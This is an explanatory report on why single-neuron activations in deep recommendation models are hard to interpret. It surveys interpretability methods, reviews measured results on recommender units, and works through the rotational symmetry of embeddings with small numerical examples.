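# Why neuron activations in deep recommendation models are hard to read

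## What an activation is in a deep recommender

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for a particular person from a catalogue too large to browse. Video platforms, shops, music services and social networks use them. Most rely on collaborative filtering, which predicts what a person will pick next from the recorded behaviour of many people, on the assumption that people who behaved alike before will continue to do so. A deep recommender makes this prediction with a neural network. It converts a history of clicks, views and ratings into long lists of numbers, then converts those numbers into a ranking. An engineer can print out every number, but saying what any one of them stands for is much harder. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists the "opaque nature of neuron activations"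 as one of two obstacles to interpreting these models, along with the many different kinds of model that exist.

### From an ID to a ranked list

A deep recommender learns from a log of which users interacted with which items. *Neural Collaborative Filtering* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2017) represents this log as a table with a row for each user and a column for each item, holding a 1 for each recorded interaction and a 0 everywhere else. A 1 does not mean that the user liked the item, and a 0 may only mean that they never came across it. Even so, two people who watched the same films probably resemble each other, and so do two films with the same audience, whatever the films are about. *Neural Graph Collaborative Filtering* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "collaborative signal" for this information, which comes from the interactions without any description of the items.

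In the simplest designs, a user or an item enters the model as an identity code, such as "book #892" or "movie #4200" (Li, Salah and colleagues, 2026, *IDs That Mean Something*). The model uses the code only to look up a row in a table. That row, a learned list of numbers, is the embedding of the user or item. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) used 20 numbers per embedding for a collection of film ratings and 100 for a collection of music listening. In industrial systems the tables are enormous, and they hold the vast majority of a conventional model's parameters, according to *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind and YouTube.

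Each position in an embedding is a unit, and so is each position in the later layers of a network. An activation is the number that one unit holds for one particular input. (Papers also say "neuron" or "dimension" for a unit.)

Suppose the embeddings have only two units. User 7 has the embedding (2, 1), so the first unit's activation for user 7 is 2. To score a film, the model takes the dot product of the user's and the film's embeddings, which means it multiplies their first numbers together, multiplies their second numbers together, and adds the results.

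| Film | Embedding | From the first unit | From the second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1.5, 0.5) | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| B | (0.5, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | (−1, 1) | −2 | 1 | −1 |

User 7 gets the list A, B, C. User 8, with the embedding (0, 2), would get scores of 1, 4 and 2 for A, B and C, and so the list B, C, A. A real system does the same with longer embeddings and millions of items.

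### Where the activations sit

The example is a complete recommender that uses matrix factorization, the oldest of the four designs described here. It computes a score as the sum *p*₁*q*₁ + *p*₂*q*₂ + … over all the units, where *p* is the user's embedding and *q* is the item's. There are no further layers, so the only activations are the numbers in the embeddings. These are fixed once training ends, so user 7's first activation is 2 whichever film is being scored.

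"Neural Collaborative Filtering", by He and colleagues, replaces the dot product with a network. It joins the user's and the item's embeddings into one list and passes that list through several layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant, and applies a simple function, usually ReLU, which turns negative results into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Take a unit with the weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 and no constant. For user 7 and film A, it computes 2 − 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2. For user 7 and film B, the sum is −0.5, so the activation is 0, and it is also 0 for film C. For user 8 and film A, the sum is −1, so the activation is again 0. An activation in such a layer is therefore computed for a user and a film together, so a label like "horror film" or "horror fan", which describes only one of them, may be the wrong kind of label.

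Networks that rank a shortlist of candidates on large platforms have the same general structure. The version that Arviv and colleagues examined had layers of 64, 32 and 16 units. The extra layers may not help. In *Neural Collaborative Filtering vs. Matrix Factorization Revisited*, Rendle, Krichene and colleagues (2020) revisited the original experiments and found that a properly tuned dot product substantially outperforms the learned network, which also takes too much computation to run over a whole catalogue in production. Dot products therefore remain in use, and most attempts to read these models still start with the embeddings.

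Graph models represent the log as a network of links between users and items. If user 1 and user 2 watched the same film, and user 2 also watched a second film, a path leads from user 1 to that second film. The more such paths there are, the stronger the case for recommending it. Wang and colleagues built this into the embeddings by combining each user's numbers with those of the items the user had interacted with, applying weight matrices and a variant of ReLU at every step. In *LightGCN*, He, Li and colleagues (2020) removed both, reasoning that an ID "has no concrete semantics besides being an identifier" and that transforming it repeatedly would gain nothing. Removing both from the earlier model raised recall on Gowalla, a dataset of location check-ins, from 0.1547 to 0.1742. Recall is the share of a user's held-back items that appear in the recommended list.

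In LightGCN, a user's embedding at the next layer is the sum of the embeddings of the items they interacted with, each divided by √(number of items the user has) × √(number of users the item has). If user 7 has watched films A and B, and each film has two viewers, each film's embedding is halved and the sum is (1, 1.25). The model then averages the layers, so with one such step user 7's starting embedding of (2, 1) becomes (1.5, 1.125). Training adjusts only the starting embeddings. Every activation in LightGCN is therefore a weighted sum of starting embedding values, with no ReLU, so the difficulty of reading it cannot come from depth or complicated functions.

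The fourth design drops the stored user altogether. SASRec, which Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, introduced, is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It works through a person's history in order:

1. It looks up the embedding of each past item and adds a second learned list of numbers for the item's place in the sequence.
2. At each place, an operation called self-attention forms a weighted average of the items up to that point, with weights that depend on how the items relate to one another.
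3. A small two-layer network with ReLU then processes the result at each place separately, and the model repeats steps 2 and 3 in further blocks.
4. The numbers at the last place act as the user's embedding, and their dot product with each item's embedding gives the score.

In this kind of transformer, there are activations at every position in the history and in every block, and they change with each new click. Kang and McAuley also tried adding a stored user embedding and saw no improvement. *RecRec* (Deng, Karatzoglou and colleagues, 2026) reports that these transformers have become the de facto standard for sequential recommendation, and that they still usually predict from the final position alone, which compresses the entire history into one list of numbers.

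Generative recommenders are the successors of these models. In the most common form, engineers first give every item a short code. They start with a numerical description of each item's content, group the items into clusters, and subtract the centre of each item's cluster from its description. They then cluster what is left and repeat. The cluster numbers, in order, form the code. The model takes a user's history and produces the next item's code piece by piece, much as a language model produces words. Gusak and Frolov (2026), in *Codebook-Based Semantic IDs in Generative Recommendation*, list Kuaishou, Taobao, Tencent, YouTube and Spotify among the adopters. According to the OneRec Team's *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), the team's model handles about 25% of queries at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and each video's code has three pieces. The largest versions of the model have 1,024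 activations at each position in each main layer.

Other recent systems also use a transformer but predict actions. *Beyond Interleaving* (Cheng, 2026) describes Meta's HSTU ranker as taking in alternating items and user reactions and predicting the next reaction. The social network X uses a similar approach. In xAI's *X algorithm*, the published code for X's feed, a transformer derived from the language model Grok estimates the probability of each kind of engagement with a post, and the post's score is a weighted combination of those estimates.

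Older designs can still compete with newer ones. Gusak and Frolov retrained SASRec with a better loss function on a small public dataset of Amazon beauty products and got a top-ten recall of 0.0875, against 0.0648 for TIGER, the model that later recommenders followed in generating item codes. Datasets of that size hold around ten thousand items, while deployed systems handle ten million to a billion, so the comparison is weak evidence about a system like YouTube's. But findings about SASRec's units do concern a model that is still competitive on the datasets researchers usually use for this work.

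### What training rewards

Training starts from arbitrary numbers and corrects them whenever a prediction is off. Wang and colleagues use a common rule that compares the scores of an item the user interacted with and one the user did not. The loss, which training reduces, is −ln σ(score of the first − score of the second), where σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. A separate penalty discourages large numbers.

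Suppose the log shows that user 7 watched film B and never film A. The table above scores film B at 3 and film A at 3.5, which is the wrong order and gives a loss of about 0.97. Leaving the penalty aside, the correction shifts the user's embedding in the direction of film B's numbers minus film A's, (−1, 1.5). One step of moderate size takes the embedding from (2, 1) to about (1.69, 1.47). (In practice the films' numbers would change too.) Film B now scores 3.78 and film A 3.27, so the order is right and the loss is smaller. The calculation did not use genre, mood, decade or anything else a person would use to describe a film.

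The other designs use different loss formulas, but they too score only the model's output, and no term rewards a unit for matching a human category. He and colleagues train their network to output values near 1 for recorded interactions and near 0 for a random sample of the rest. SASRec learns to predict the next item in the sequence. The *OneRec Technical Report* also describes reinforcement learning, in which Kuaishou's model generates codes for videos and receives a reward for each. The rewards cover estimated clicks, likes and watch time, whether the code corresponds to a real video, and business aims such as exposure for new uploads.

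A model can still form human categories when they help it predict. Cheng gives a toy example with one user who likes everything about dogs and dislikes everything about cats, and another with the opposite tastes. Cheng argues that as the layers repeatedly mix each item with the reactions to similar items, the model comes to separate "liked dog" from "disliked cat", "even though these abstractions are never explicitly encoded". Cheng is reasoning from an example here, without measurements. Even if such a concept forms, it may not have its own unit. The model can spread it over many units, a single unit can respond to several unrelated things (such units are called polysemantic), and the axes of an embedding are often arbitrary.

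### Reading a unit, and who wants to

The obvious way to find out what a unit does is to look at its values. An engineer picks a unit, lists the items or users with the highest activations, and asks what they have in common. In this report, "direct reading" means naming what a unit stands for from its values.

In the small example, the first unit ranks the films A, B, C. If A is a horror film, B a thriller and C a cartoon, "frightening" seems like a good name for the unit. If the films also date from 1979, 1991 and 2015, "old" seems like a good name too. Three films are too few to choose between the names, and a longer list helps only if the unit tracks a single property.

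Direct reading is a way of interpreting the model, which differs from explaining a result. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two by audience and subject. Explanations of results give users a reason for a recommendation by relating the input to the recommended item, as in "because you watched film A". Interpretation of the model shows its designers what it has learned and how it arrives at its decisions. A good explanation of a result can still leave the units obscure. Arviv and colleagues argue that existing explanation techniques clarify the outputs but leave the meaning of the embeddings opaque.

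They say opacity makes debugging harder, lowers users' trust, and raises doubts about fairness and accountability, which suggests that engineers, users, and auditors would all want readable activations. Engineers have the most immediate use for a readable unit, because it would let them trace a bad recommendation to its source and perhaps correct it without retraining the whole model. Users would benefit indirectly, through controls that act on named units. Auditors need to know what a model infers about people and whether it uses those inferences. Kuaishou's model, for instance, includes age and gender among its inputs, and an auditor who wanted to know whether gender affects the ranking could start by looking for the units that encode it.

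## Methods for reading a single neuron, and how recommender neurons score

The direct way to read a neuron starts with listing the items or users that activate it most. Researchers studying image and language networks have made this procedure more systematic. They have also added methods that compare a unit with labels, search for the input that activates it most, or change its value to see how the output changes. How well these methods work on recommenders depends on whether a recommender provides what each method requires.

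The surveys of the field sort the methods in different ways. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works and sorted the methods by the part of the network they explain: single weights, single neurons, subnetworks, or the representation in a whole layer. Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, ask whether a method changes the training or starts from a finished network, whether it explains one prediction or the whole network, and what kind of explanation comes out. The kinds are similar examples, credit for the inputs, logical rules, and "hidden semantics", their term for the meaning of units inside the network. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, cover language models and group methods by what the researcher does: look at activations, collect statistics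 over a body of text, train a classifier, or intervene in the network. (A fifth group holds the rest.)

Most examples in these surveys are images or text, which people can look at or read. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) defines an interpretation as the mapping of an abstract concept into "a domain that the human can make sense of". It lists embeddings and sequences of unknown symbols as domains that don't meet this condition. A recommender that learns from IDs takes in a sequence of unknown symbols and turns it into embeddings, so neither its input nor its embeddings meet the condition. A researcher can read its units only by using a separate catalogue of titles, genres and descriptions, which is not part of the model's input.

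### Top-activating examples

Reading a unit from its top examples applies direct reading to a whole dataset. Sajjad and colleagues describe a 2017 study in which Kádár and colleagues took the 20 five-word phrases that most activated each unit and named the themes by hand. One theme was electronic goods, such as cameras, laptops and cables.

This method can be used on a recommender as long as someone has kept the item titles. The list is easiest to read for an item embedding, where each entry is one film. For a user embedding, each entry is a person, so the researcher has to compare whole viewing histories. In a transformer like SASRec, the activation at each position depends on all the items up to that point, and the theme could come from any of them.

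A neuron's top examples can mislead even when they share a clear theme. In another study from the same survey, Poerner and colleagues examined a unit whose top examples were about horse racing. When they generated new text to activate the unit, they found that it responded to racing in general. A unit in a translation model had positive activations for present-tense verbs and negative ones for past-tense verbs, so a list of its highest activations would have left out the past-tense verbs.

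Embeddings can be two-sided in the same way. In the example of user 7 and the three films, film C has −1 in its first unit. For a user with −2 in that unit, the unit would add 2 to film C's score, because −2 × −1 = 2. The negative end of a unit can therefore matter as much as the positive end, so a researcher needs to read both. Units that follow a ReLU don't have this problem because their activations are never negative.

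### Matching units to labelled concepts

A researcher can also start from the concept and look for the unit. Network Dissection, a method for image networks that Zhang and colleagues describe, uses images in which people have marked every pixel that belongs to, say, a car. It marks the places where a unit's activation exceeds a threshold, and divides the overlap between the two areas by their combined area:

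score = |*M* ∩ *L*| / |*M* ∪ *L*|

Here *M* is the set of places where the unit is active and *L* is the set of places with the label. The same formula works for films. Suppose a catalogue has 100 horror films and a unit exceeds its threshold on 80 films, 40 of them horror. The two sets share 40 films and together contain 140, so the score is 40/140, or about 0.29. A perfect match would score 1. A researcher can also score a unit without a threshold, by correlating its activation with the label (1 for horror, 0 for everything else) or by comparing its average activation for horror films with the average for the rest.

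A linear probe uses all the units in a layer at once. The researcher trains a simple classifier to detect the label from the activations, then checks which units have the largest weights. The ranking depends partly on the penalty used to train the classifier. According to Sajjad and colleagues, an L1 penalty concentrates the weight on very few units, while an L2 penalty spreads it over a group. Räuker and colleagues caution that a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

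All of these scores need labels, and recommendation datasets vary widely in the labels they provide. MovieLens, a collection of film ratings, includes genres. In the Amazon grocery data that Wang and colleagues used to study sparse autoencoders, every item has the same category label, "Grocery and Gourmet Food", so the label can't distinguish one item from another. Music4All, a collection of listening histories, has 853 genre labels. Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, found them messy and kept the 20 most popular. Labels also can't help identify a neuron that responds to a taste the dataset doesn't record.

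### Synthesized inputs

Examples from a dataset can show only what the dataset contains. The alternative is to create an input that activates the unit as strongly as possible. (*DORA* (2022), a paper on image networks, uses the terms "data-aware" for the first approach and "data-agnostic" for the second.) The researcher starts with an arbitrary image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. For a unit in the top layer that stands for a class, Montavon and colleagues write the quantity to maximize as

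log *p*(class | *x*) − *λ*‖*x*‖²

where *x* is the image, the first term rewards images that the network assigns to the class, and the second term discourages extreme pixel values by an amount that *λ* controls.

The resulting images often look unnatural, so researchers replace the second term with a model of what real images look like. The images may then reflect the image model more than the network. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) lists this risk among the open problems. Montavon and colleagues warn that an image model that overfits can hide the network's failures.

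A more basic problem for recommenders is that an item ID, unlike a pixel's brightness, cannot change slightly, because there is nothing between film 4200 and film 4201. Words pose the same difficulty in language models. Poerner and colleagues used a smooth approximation to the choice of a word, but Sajjad and colleagues note that such methods often produce nonsensical sentences. In a recommender, a researcher could optimize the embedding instead of the ID, but the result would usually be a list of numbers that doesn't match any film's embedding. Trying every possible history is also infeasible. Wang and colleagues' version of MovieLens has 3,125 films, which allows about 10³⁵ different sequences of ten.

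That leaves only natural examples, which may not be much of a disadvantage. Räuker and colleagues cite an experiment on image networks in which natural examples helped people predict a unit's responses better than synthesized images did.

### Ablation and gradients

A unit can have a clear theme and still make no difference to the output. Ablation tests this by setting the unit to zero or to its average and running the model again. User 7, with the embedding (2, 1), gets the list A, B, C. With the first unit at zero, the scores are 0.5, 2 and 1, and the list becomes B, C, A. If the unit's average over all users is 1, setting it to that average gives scores of 2, 2.5 and 0, and the list becomes B, A, C. Both versions show that the unit put film A at the top, but film A comes last when the unit is set to zero, and film C comes last when it is set to the average. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting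 Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, give a reason for using the average, which is that a value of zero may produce activations that never occur in normal operation.

Gradients measure how fast the output changes as an activation changes, without removing anything. Film A's score rises by 1.5 when user 7's first activation rises by 1, so the gradient is 1.5. Multiplying it by the activation gives 1.5 × 2 = 3, the unit's contribution to the score. Montavon and colleagues stress that the gradient and the contribution measure different things. For an image network that detects cars, the gradient shows what would make the image more or less like a car, while a decomposition of the score shows what makes it a car at all. The calculation is exact for a dot product, but in a deeper network the gradient describes only small changes around the current input.

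Researchers can use both methods on any recommender they can run and inspect, without titles or labels. Because the methods don't use that information, they can't provide a name for a unit. Sajjad and colleagues recommend combining them with a method that can, such as a search for top-activating examples.

Researchers now expect this kind of combination. Kadem and Zheng trace the change in work on attention heads, the parts of a transformer that decide how much weight each earlier item gets. Early studies treated those weights as explanations of the output. Later researchers removed heads one at a time and found that some with the highest weights mattered very little. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, requires a causal test before a labelled feature is treated as scientifically useful. Räuker and colleagues had already complained that researchers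 present the output of these methods as conclusions when it is only a source of hypotheses, and that they tend to show the units that worked best.

### Polysemantic and frivolous units

Räuker and colleagues warn that some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so a label for such a unit is likely to be wrong or incomplete. The unit in the horror example was active on 80 films, 40 of which were not horror. If those 40 were all musicals, a researcher who checked only for horror would conclude that the unit was a mediocre horror detector and miss its response to musicals.

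Frivolous units are unimportant to the network. Some are prunable, meaning that ablating them does no harm. Others are redundant, meaning that an engineer can remove them by reworking the weights around them. A label for a frivolous unit may be accurate without explaining anything about the output. Redundancy also makes ablation harder to interpret because, as Kadem and Zheng point out, removing one of two components that do the same job changes little, even though removing both changes a lot.

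Frivolous units are common in language models. A 2020 study by Dalvi and colleagues, cited by Sajjad and colleagues, found that 85% of the units across the network were redundant and that at least 92% could be removed when the model served a single task. The recommenders in the two studies below have layers of 64 units, compared with 768 in the language model BERT, so a smaller share of their units may be redundant. Neither study reports how many of the raw units are frivolous.

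It is hard to judge how well any method handles these hazards, because there is no agreed list of which units encode which concepts. Sajjad and colleagues noted this in 2021, and Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, still describe it as a limit on progress. To serve as a reference, they built a small language model in which only a few units in each wide layer can be active at once. On an automated test of readability, its units scored 43% higher than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. A unit's readability therefore depends partly on the model's design, and ordinary recommenders do not limit active units in this way.

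### Scores from a language model's labels

Wang and colleagues mainly study sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few learned directions. For comparison, they ran the same test on the recommenders' own units. The four recommenders were matrix factorization, LightGCN, SASRec and TiMiRec, a sequential model that allows for several interests per user. They trained each one separately on grocery reviews from Amazon, film ratings from MovieLens, listening records from LastFM and business reviews from Yelp. In all 16 combinations, they read the 64 numbers that represent the user just before the model compares the user with the items.

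The test has five steps:

1. For each user, record the unit's activation, the user's history and the item that the model ranks first. Convert the activation to a level from 0 to 10, where 0 means no activation and the other levels divide the remaining cases into equal groups.
2. Take the ten cases with the highest activations and set five of them aside at random.
3. Show the other five to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, and ask for one sentence on what the unit responds to.
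4. Show the language model that sentence and ten further cases, made up of the five set aside and five random cases at level 0. Ask it to predict the level of each. A prediction above 5 counts as "active".
5. Divide the number of correct predictions by ten. The result is the unit's confidence score.

A score of 0.8 means eight correct predictions out of ten. The table shows how many of the 64 units reached that score.

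| Recommender | Amazon | MovieLens | LastFM | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| LightGCN | 2 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| SASRec | 10 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| TiMiRec | 10 | 7 | 11 | 3 |

The total is 85 of 1,024 units, or about 8%. The two sequential models account for 54 of the 85.

Some of those passes are probably luck. A language model that answered each case by coin toss would get at least eight out of ten right with a probability of 56 in 1,024, so about 56 units would pass with meaningless labels. The real number is probably lower, because Llama was told that most activations will be 0, and a model that usually answers "inactive" rarely gets eight right by chance. Still, ten cases per unit are too few to distinguish a good label from a lucky one with much certainty.

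The choice of cases also makes the test lenient. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Weng and colleagues, 2025) put 19 ways of evaluating unit labels into one framework and ran two sanity checks on the scores. Scores that rely on a mixture of top-activating and random cases were among those that failed. The test used here is close to that design and includes no cases from the middle of the range. Suppose a unit's ten highest cases all lead to horror films, and the next thousand lead to westerns and musicals. The label "horror films" could get a perfect score even though it is wrong about nearly everything the unit does.

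Other parts of the test lower the count. Llama-3-8B dates from 2024 and was small even then. Wang and colleagues suggest using a stronger model and a more robust check. They also tried a simple method that labels each unit with the most distinctive word in its items' descriptions. On Yelp, this produced 27 verified labels across the four recommenders, compared with Llama's 11. The word method has its own scoring rule, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that Llama missed some themes. Only about one in eight of the sparse autoencoders' latents passed the Llama test, which also suggests that the test is hard to pass.

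Pairing activations with recommended items also adds noise, because the model's top-ranked item depends on all 64 units. A user can have the highest activation in the dataset for one unit and still get a top recommendation that depends more on the other 63. For matrix factorization, a researcher could avoid this by sorting the items by their own embedding values.

Negative values are a more serious problem. In a sparse autoencoder, most latents are exactly zero for any given user, so "no activation" has a clear meaning. A number in a user embedding is almost never exactly zero and is often negative, and the definition of the levels includes no rule for negative values. If they count as level 0, the "inactive" cases include users at the far negative end, who may have a distinct taste that the label cannot cover. If they are spread over the ten levels instead, hardly any cases are left at level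 0. Either way, a unit that puts horror at one end and children's films at the other gets credit for at most one theme.

Wang and colleagues also used a measure that doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. They compared the embeddings of the two items that most activated each unit, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. For SASRec on MovieLens, the average similarity was 0.45, compared with 0.21 between the concepts of different units. For matrix factorization on MovieLens, it was 0.18, compared with 0.47, so by this measure the top two items of a single unit were less alike than the concepts of different units. Matrix factorization showed the same reversal on all four datasets. However, the averages cover only concepts with a confidence score of at least 0.8, and Llama's labels produced only two such concepts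 for matrix factorization on MovieLens.

### Scores from genre labels

Klenitskiy and colleagues used the labels in the catalogue instead of a language model. They trained two transformers with 64 units per layer, GPTRec and BERT4Rec. GPTRec is very similar to SASRec, while BERT4Rec can also use items that come later in the sequence. They took the activations from the first of three blocks (other blocks gave similar results), computed the correlation between every unit and every genre, and kept the unit with the highest correlation for each genre. They repeated this for the 20 most frequent actors, production companies, countries and directors.

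| Labels | Model and dataset | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Film genres | BERT4Rec, MovieLens-20M | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Music genres | GPTRec, Music4All | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Actors | GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Companies | GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Countries | GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
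| Directors | GPTRec, MovieLens-20M | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.28 |

These figures are low. The square of a correlation gives the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to 4%. Each figure is also inflated because it comes from the best of 64 units, and the largest of 64 correlations will be above zero even if no unit is related to the genre.

Labels finer than genres did no better. The best unit's correlation averaged 0.15 for actors and 0.13 for directors, lower than for genres. The coarseness of genres could still partly explain their low scores, since "Drama" covers 47% of the data points in MovieLens-20M, and a unit that responded only to courtroom dramas would correlate weakly with it.

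Correlation also gives lower scores to rare labels. Suppose a unit's average activation is one standard deviation higher for films with a label than for films without it. The correlation would be about 0.45 if the label was "drama" but only 0.10 if it was "film noir", which makes up 1.1% of the data points. The low scores for rare genres, actors and directors may therefore hide some real differences. Rarity does not explain the low scores for common genres. No unit in GPTRec correlated with any film genre above 0.33, which for drama would mean a gap of at most 0.7 standard deviations. Klenitskiy and colleagues also computed a score that ignores how common a label is (the area under the ROC curve), but found it less informative because it can give high scores to units that are active on many films outside the genre. Oikarinen and colleagues list the same score among those that fail their checks.

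Klenitskiy and colleagues describe choosing the unit with the highest correlation, but a unit with a correlation of −0.4 would be just as informative as one with 0.4. Ignoring the sign would probably have only a small effect on the averages. If the correlations for a genre follow a bell curve around zero, it would raise the highest correlation among 64 units by roughly a tenth, from 0.20 to about 0.22.

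Klenitskiy and colleagues trained linear probes to detect the same genres from the same kind of activations, and the average correlation was 0.7. Probes have the advantage of learning from the labels, but coarse genres and the penalty for rare ones affect their scores too, so these problems don't easily explain why single neurons score lower. The 64 units together contain a good deal of information about genre, but even the best single unit captures only a small part of it.

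## Why the axes of an embedding have no fixed meaning

Single units may match genres poorly because the units are arbitrary axes. If a recommender scores items with a dot product, rotating all of its embeddings together doesn't change any recommendation. Nothing in training therefore pushes a unit to line up with horror films or any other taste, and two copies of the same model, differing only by a rotation, can have completely different activations.

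### Rotating every embedding at once

An embedding with two units can be plotted as a point on graph paper, with its activations as coordinates. Rotating the axes changes the coordinates without moving the points, so their distances from the origin and the angles between them stay the same. The dot product depends only on these distances and angles, so it stays the same too.

In matrix notation, a rotation multiplies each embedding by a matrix *Q* for which *Q*ᵀ*Q* is the identity matrix, the matrix that leaves every embedding unchanged. For a user *u* and an item *v*:

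(*Qu*)·(*Qv*) = *u*ᵀ*Q*ᵀ*Qv* = *u*ᵀ*v* = *u*·*v*

The loss depends on the embeddings only through the scores, so the rotation leaves it unchanged too. The usual penalty on large numbers, the L2 penalty, adds up the squares of all the numbers in the embeddings. That total is the sum of the embeddings' squared lengths, which the rotation also preserves. Because their scores are the same, the rotated model and the original get the same results on any test of accuracy.

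Take user 7, with the embedding (2, 1), and a new film D, with the embedding (1, 3).

| Axes | User 7 | Film D | From the first unit | From the second unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1) | (1, 3) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | (0.71, 2.12) | (−1.41, 2.83) | −1 | 6 | 5 |

Both units raise the film's score on the original axes, but on the rotated axes the first unit lowers it and the second contributes more than the whole score. Both breakdowns are exact, yet they contradict each other. Ablation results also conflict, because setting the first unit to zero lowers the score to 3 on the original axes but raises it to 6 on the rotated ones. At other angles, the first unit's contribution ranges from about −1.04 to 6.04.

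Longer embeddings can rotate in more ways. Specifying a rotation takes 190 angles in 20 dimensions and 2,016 in 64. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) trained a matrix factorization model on Amazon fashion data with 20 numbers per embedding, a dot product and an L2 penalty, a setup that is exactly symmetric under rotation.

Without a penalty, there is even more freedom. An engineer can multiply every user embedding by any invertible matrix *A* and every item embedding by the transpose of its inverse, *A*⁻ᵀ:

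(*Au*)·(*A*⁻ᵀ*v*) = *u*ᵀ*A*ᵀ*A*⁻ᵀ*v* = *u*·*v*

One such change multiplies every user's first number by 10 and divides every item's first number by 10. User 7 becomes (20, 1) and film D becomes (0.1, 3). The two units still contribute 2 and 3, but the user's first activation is now ten times as large. An L2 penalty would discourage this change, because it raises the sum of squares for these two embeddings from 15 to about 410.

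### Cosine similarity

Engineers often use cosine similarity to find similar items. It depends only on the angle between two embeddings, so rotating both in the same way doesn't change it, though it does change the values of single units. But Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) found in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity can be arbitrary too, depending on the regularization penalty used in training.

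They compared two penalties for matrix factorization. The more familiar one applies to the user embeddings and the item embeddings separately. The other applies only to the product of the two matrices that the model learns, so an engineer can multiply an axis of the user embeddings by any nonzero number and divide the same axis of the item embeddings by that number without changing the penalty. The table shows what this does to films A and C from the earlier example. In the second and third rows, the matching number in every user embedding is multiplied by 10, so all the scores stay the same.

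| Change to every item | Film A | Film C | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.5, 0.5) | (−1, 1) | −0.45 |
| First number divided by 10 | (0.15, 0.5) | (−0.1, 1) | 0.92 |
| Second number divided by 10 | (1.5, 0.05) | (−1, 0.1) | −0.99 |

The films can appear nearly opposite or nearly identical, depending on a choice that has no effect on the recommendations. In an extreme case, Steck and colleagues showed that if a model has as many dimensions as items, one permitted rescaling makes the cosine similarity between any two different items exactly zero. They also trained 50-dimensional embeddings on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters. Three reasonable rescalings of the same trained model gave very different results for which items were similar.

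With separate penalties, the similarities are unique, although Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best ones. The embedding can still be rotated without changing the scores or similarities. Steck and colleagues call these rotations "irrelevant", but they matter a great deal to anyone trying to interpret a unit.

Bouhsine (2026) replied in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* that the training is at fault. Bouhsine accepts the result for recommenders trained with dot products, but argues that the problem disappears if every item embedding must have length 1 during training, since stretching an axis would change the lengths. Scaling the embeddings to length 1 afterwards doesn't help, because the arbitrary stretching has already changed the angles. The proof fails in some special cases. If every item were either (0.71, 0.71) or (0.71, −0.71), for example, an engineer could stretch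 one axis and shrink the other while keeping all the lengths at 1. A large catalogue is very unlikely to be arranged like that, so the argument holds in practice. Training with the length constraint removes the problem with cosine similarity, but it doesn't give the axes any meaning, because rotating the embeddings still leaves their lengths at 1.

### What can make an axis special

Researchers call an axis "privileged" if something in the model or its training treats it differently from other directions. Several common components make axes privileged, to very different degrees.

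ReLU restricts the choice of axes most strongly because it acts on each unit separately. Applied to (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). Rotating the same point by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The two results have different lengths, so no later rotation can turn one into the other. An engineer can still reorder the units after a ReLU or multiply them by positive numbers, but can't mix them. Each unit therefore reflects the model itself rather than an arbitrary choice of axes, though it may still respond to several unrelated things.

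A rule against negative numbers would have a similar effect. It would forbid the 45-degree rotation above, which gives film D a negative number, but small rotations would still be possible if all the embeddings were well away from the axes.

Sparsity penalties favour embeddings with many zeros. The most common is the L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the numbers. For user 7 and film D, the total is 7 on the original axes and about 7.07 on the rotated ones, so the L1 penalty slightly favours the original axes. The L2 penalty, which adds up the squares, is 15 on both.

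Adam, the optimizer that engineers most often use to train these models, also depends on the axes. It adjusts the step for each number according to how large that number's recent gradients have been. When user 7 had watched film B and never film A, the correction to the user's embedding pointed in the direction (−1, 1.5). Plain gradient descent moves the embedding in that direction whatever the axes. Adam's first step changes both numbers by the same amount, so it moves in the direction (−1, 1). On axes rotated by 45 degrees, Adam also steps by (−1, 1), but that step is (0, 1.41) on the original axes, so two models that start out equivalent become different after one step.

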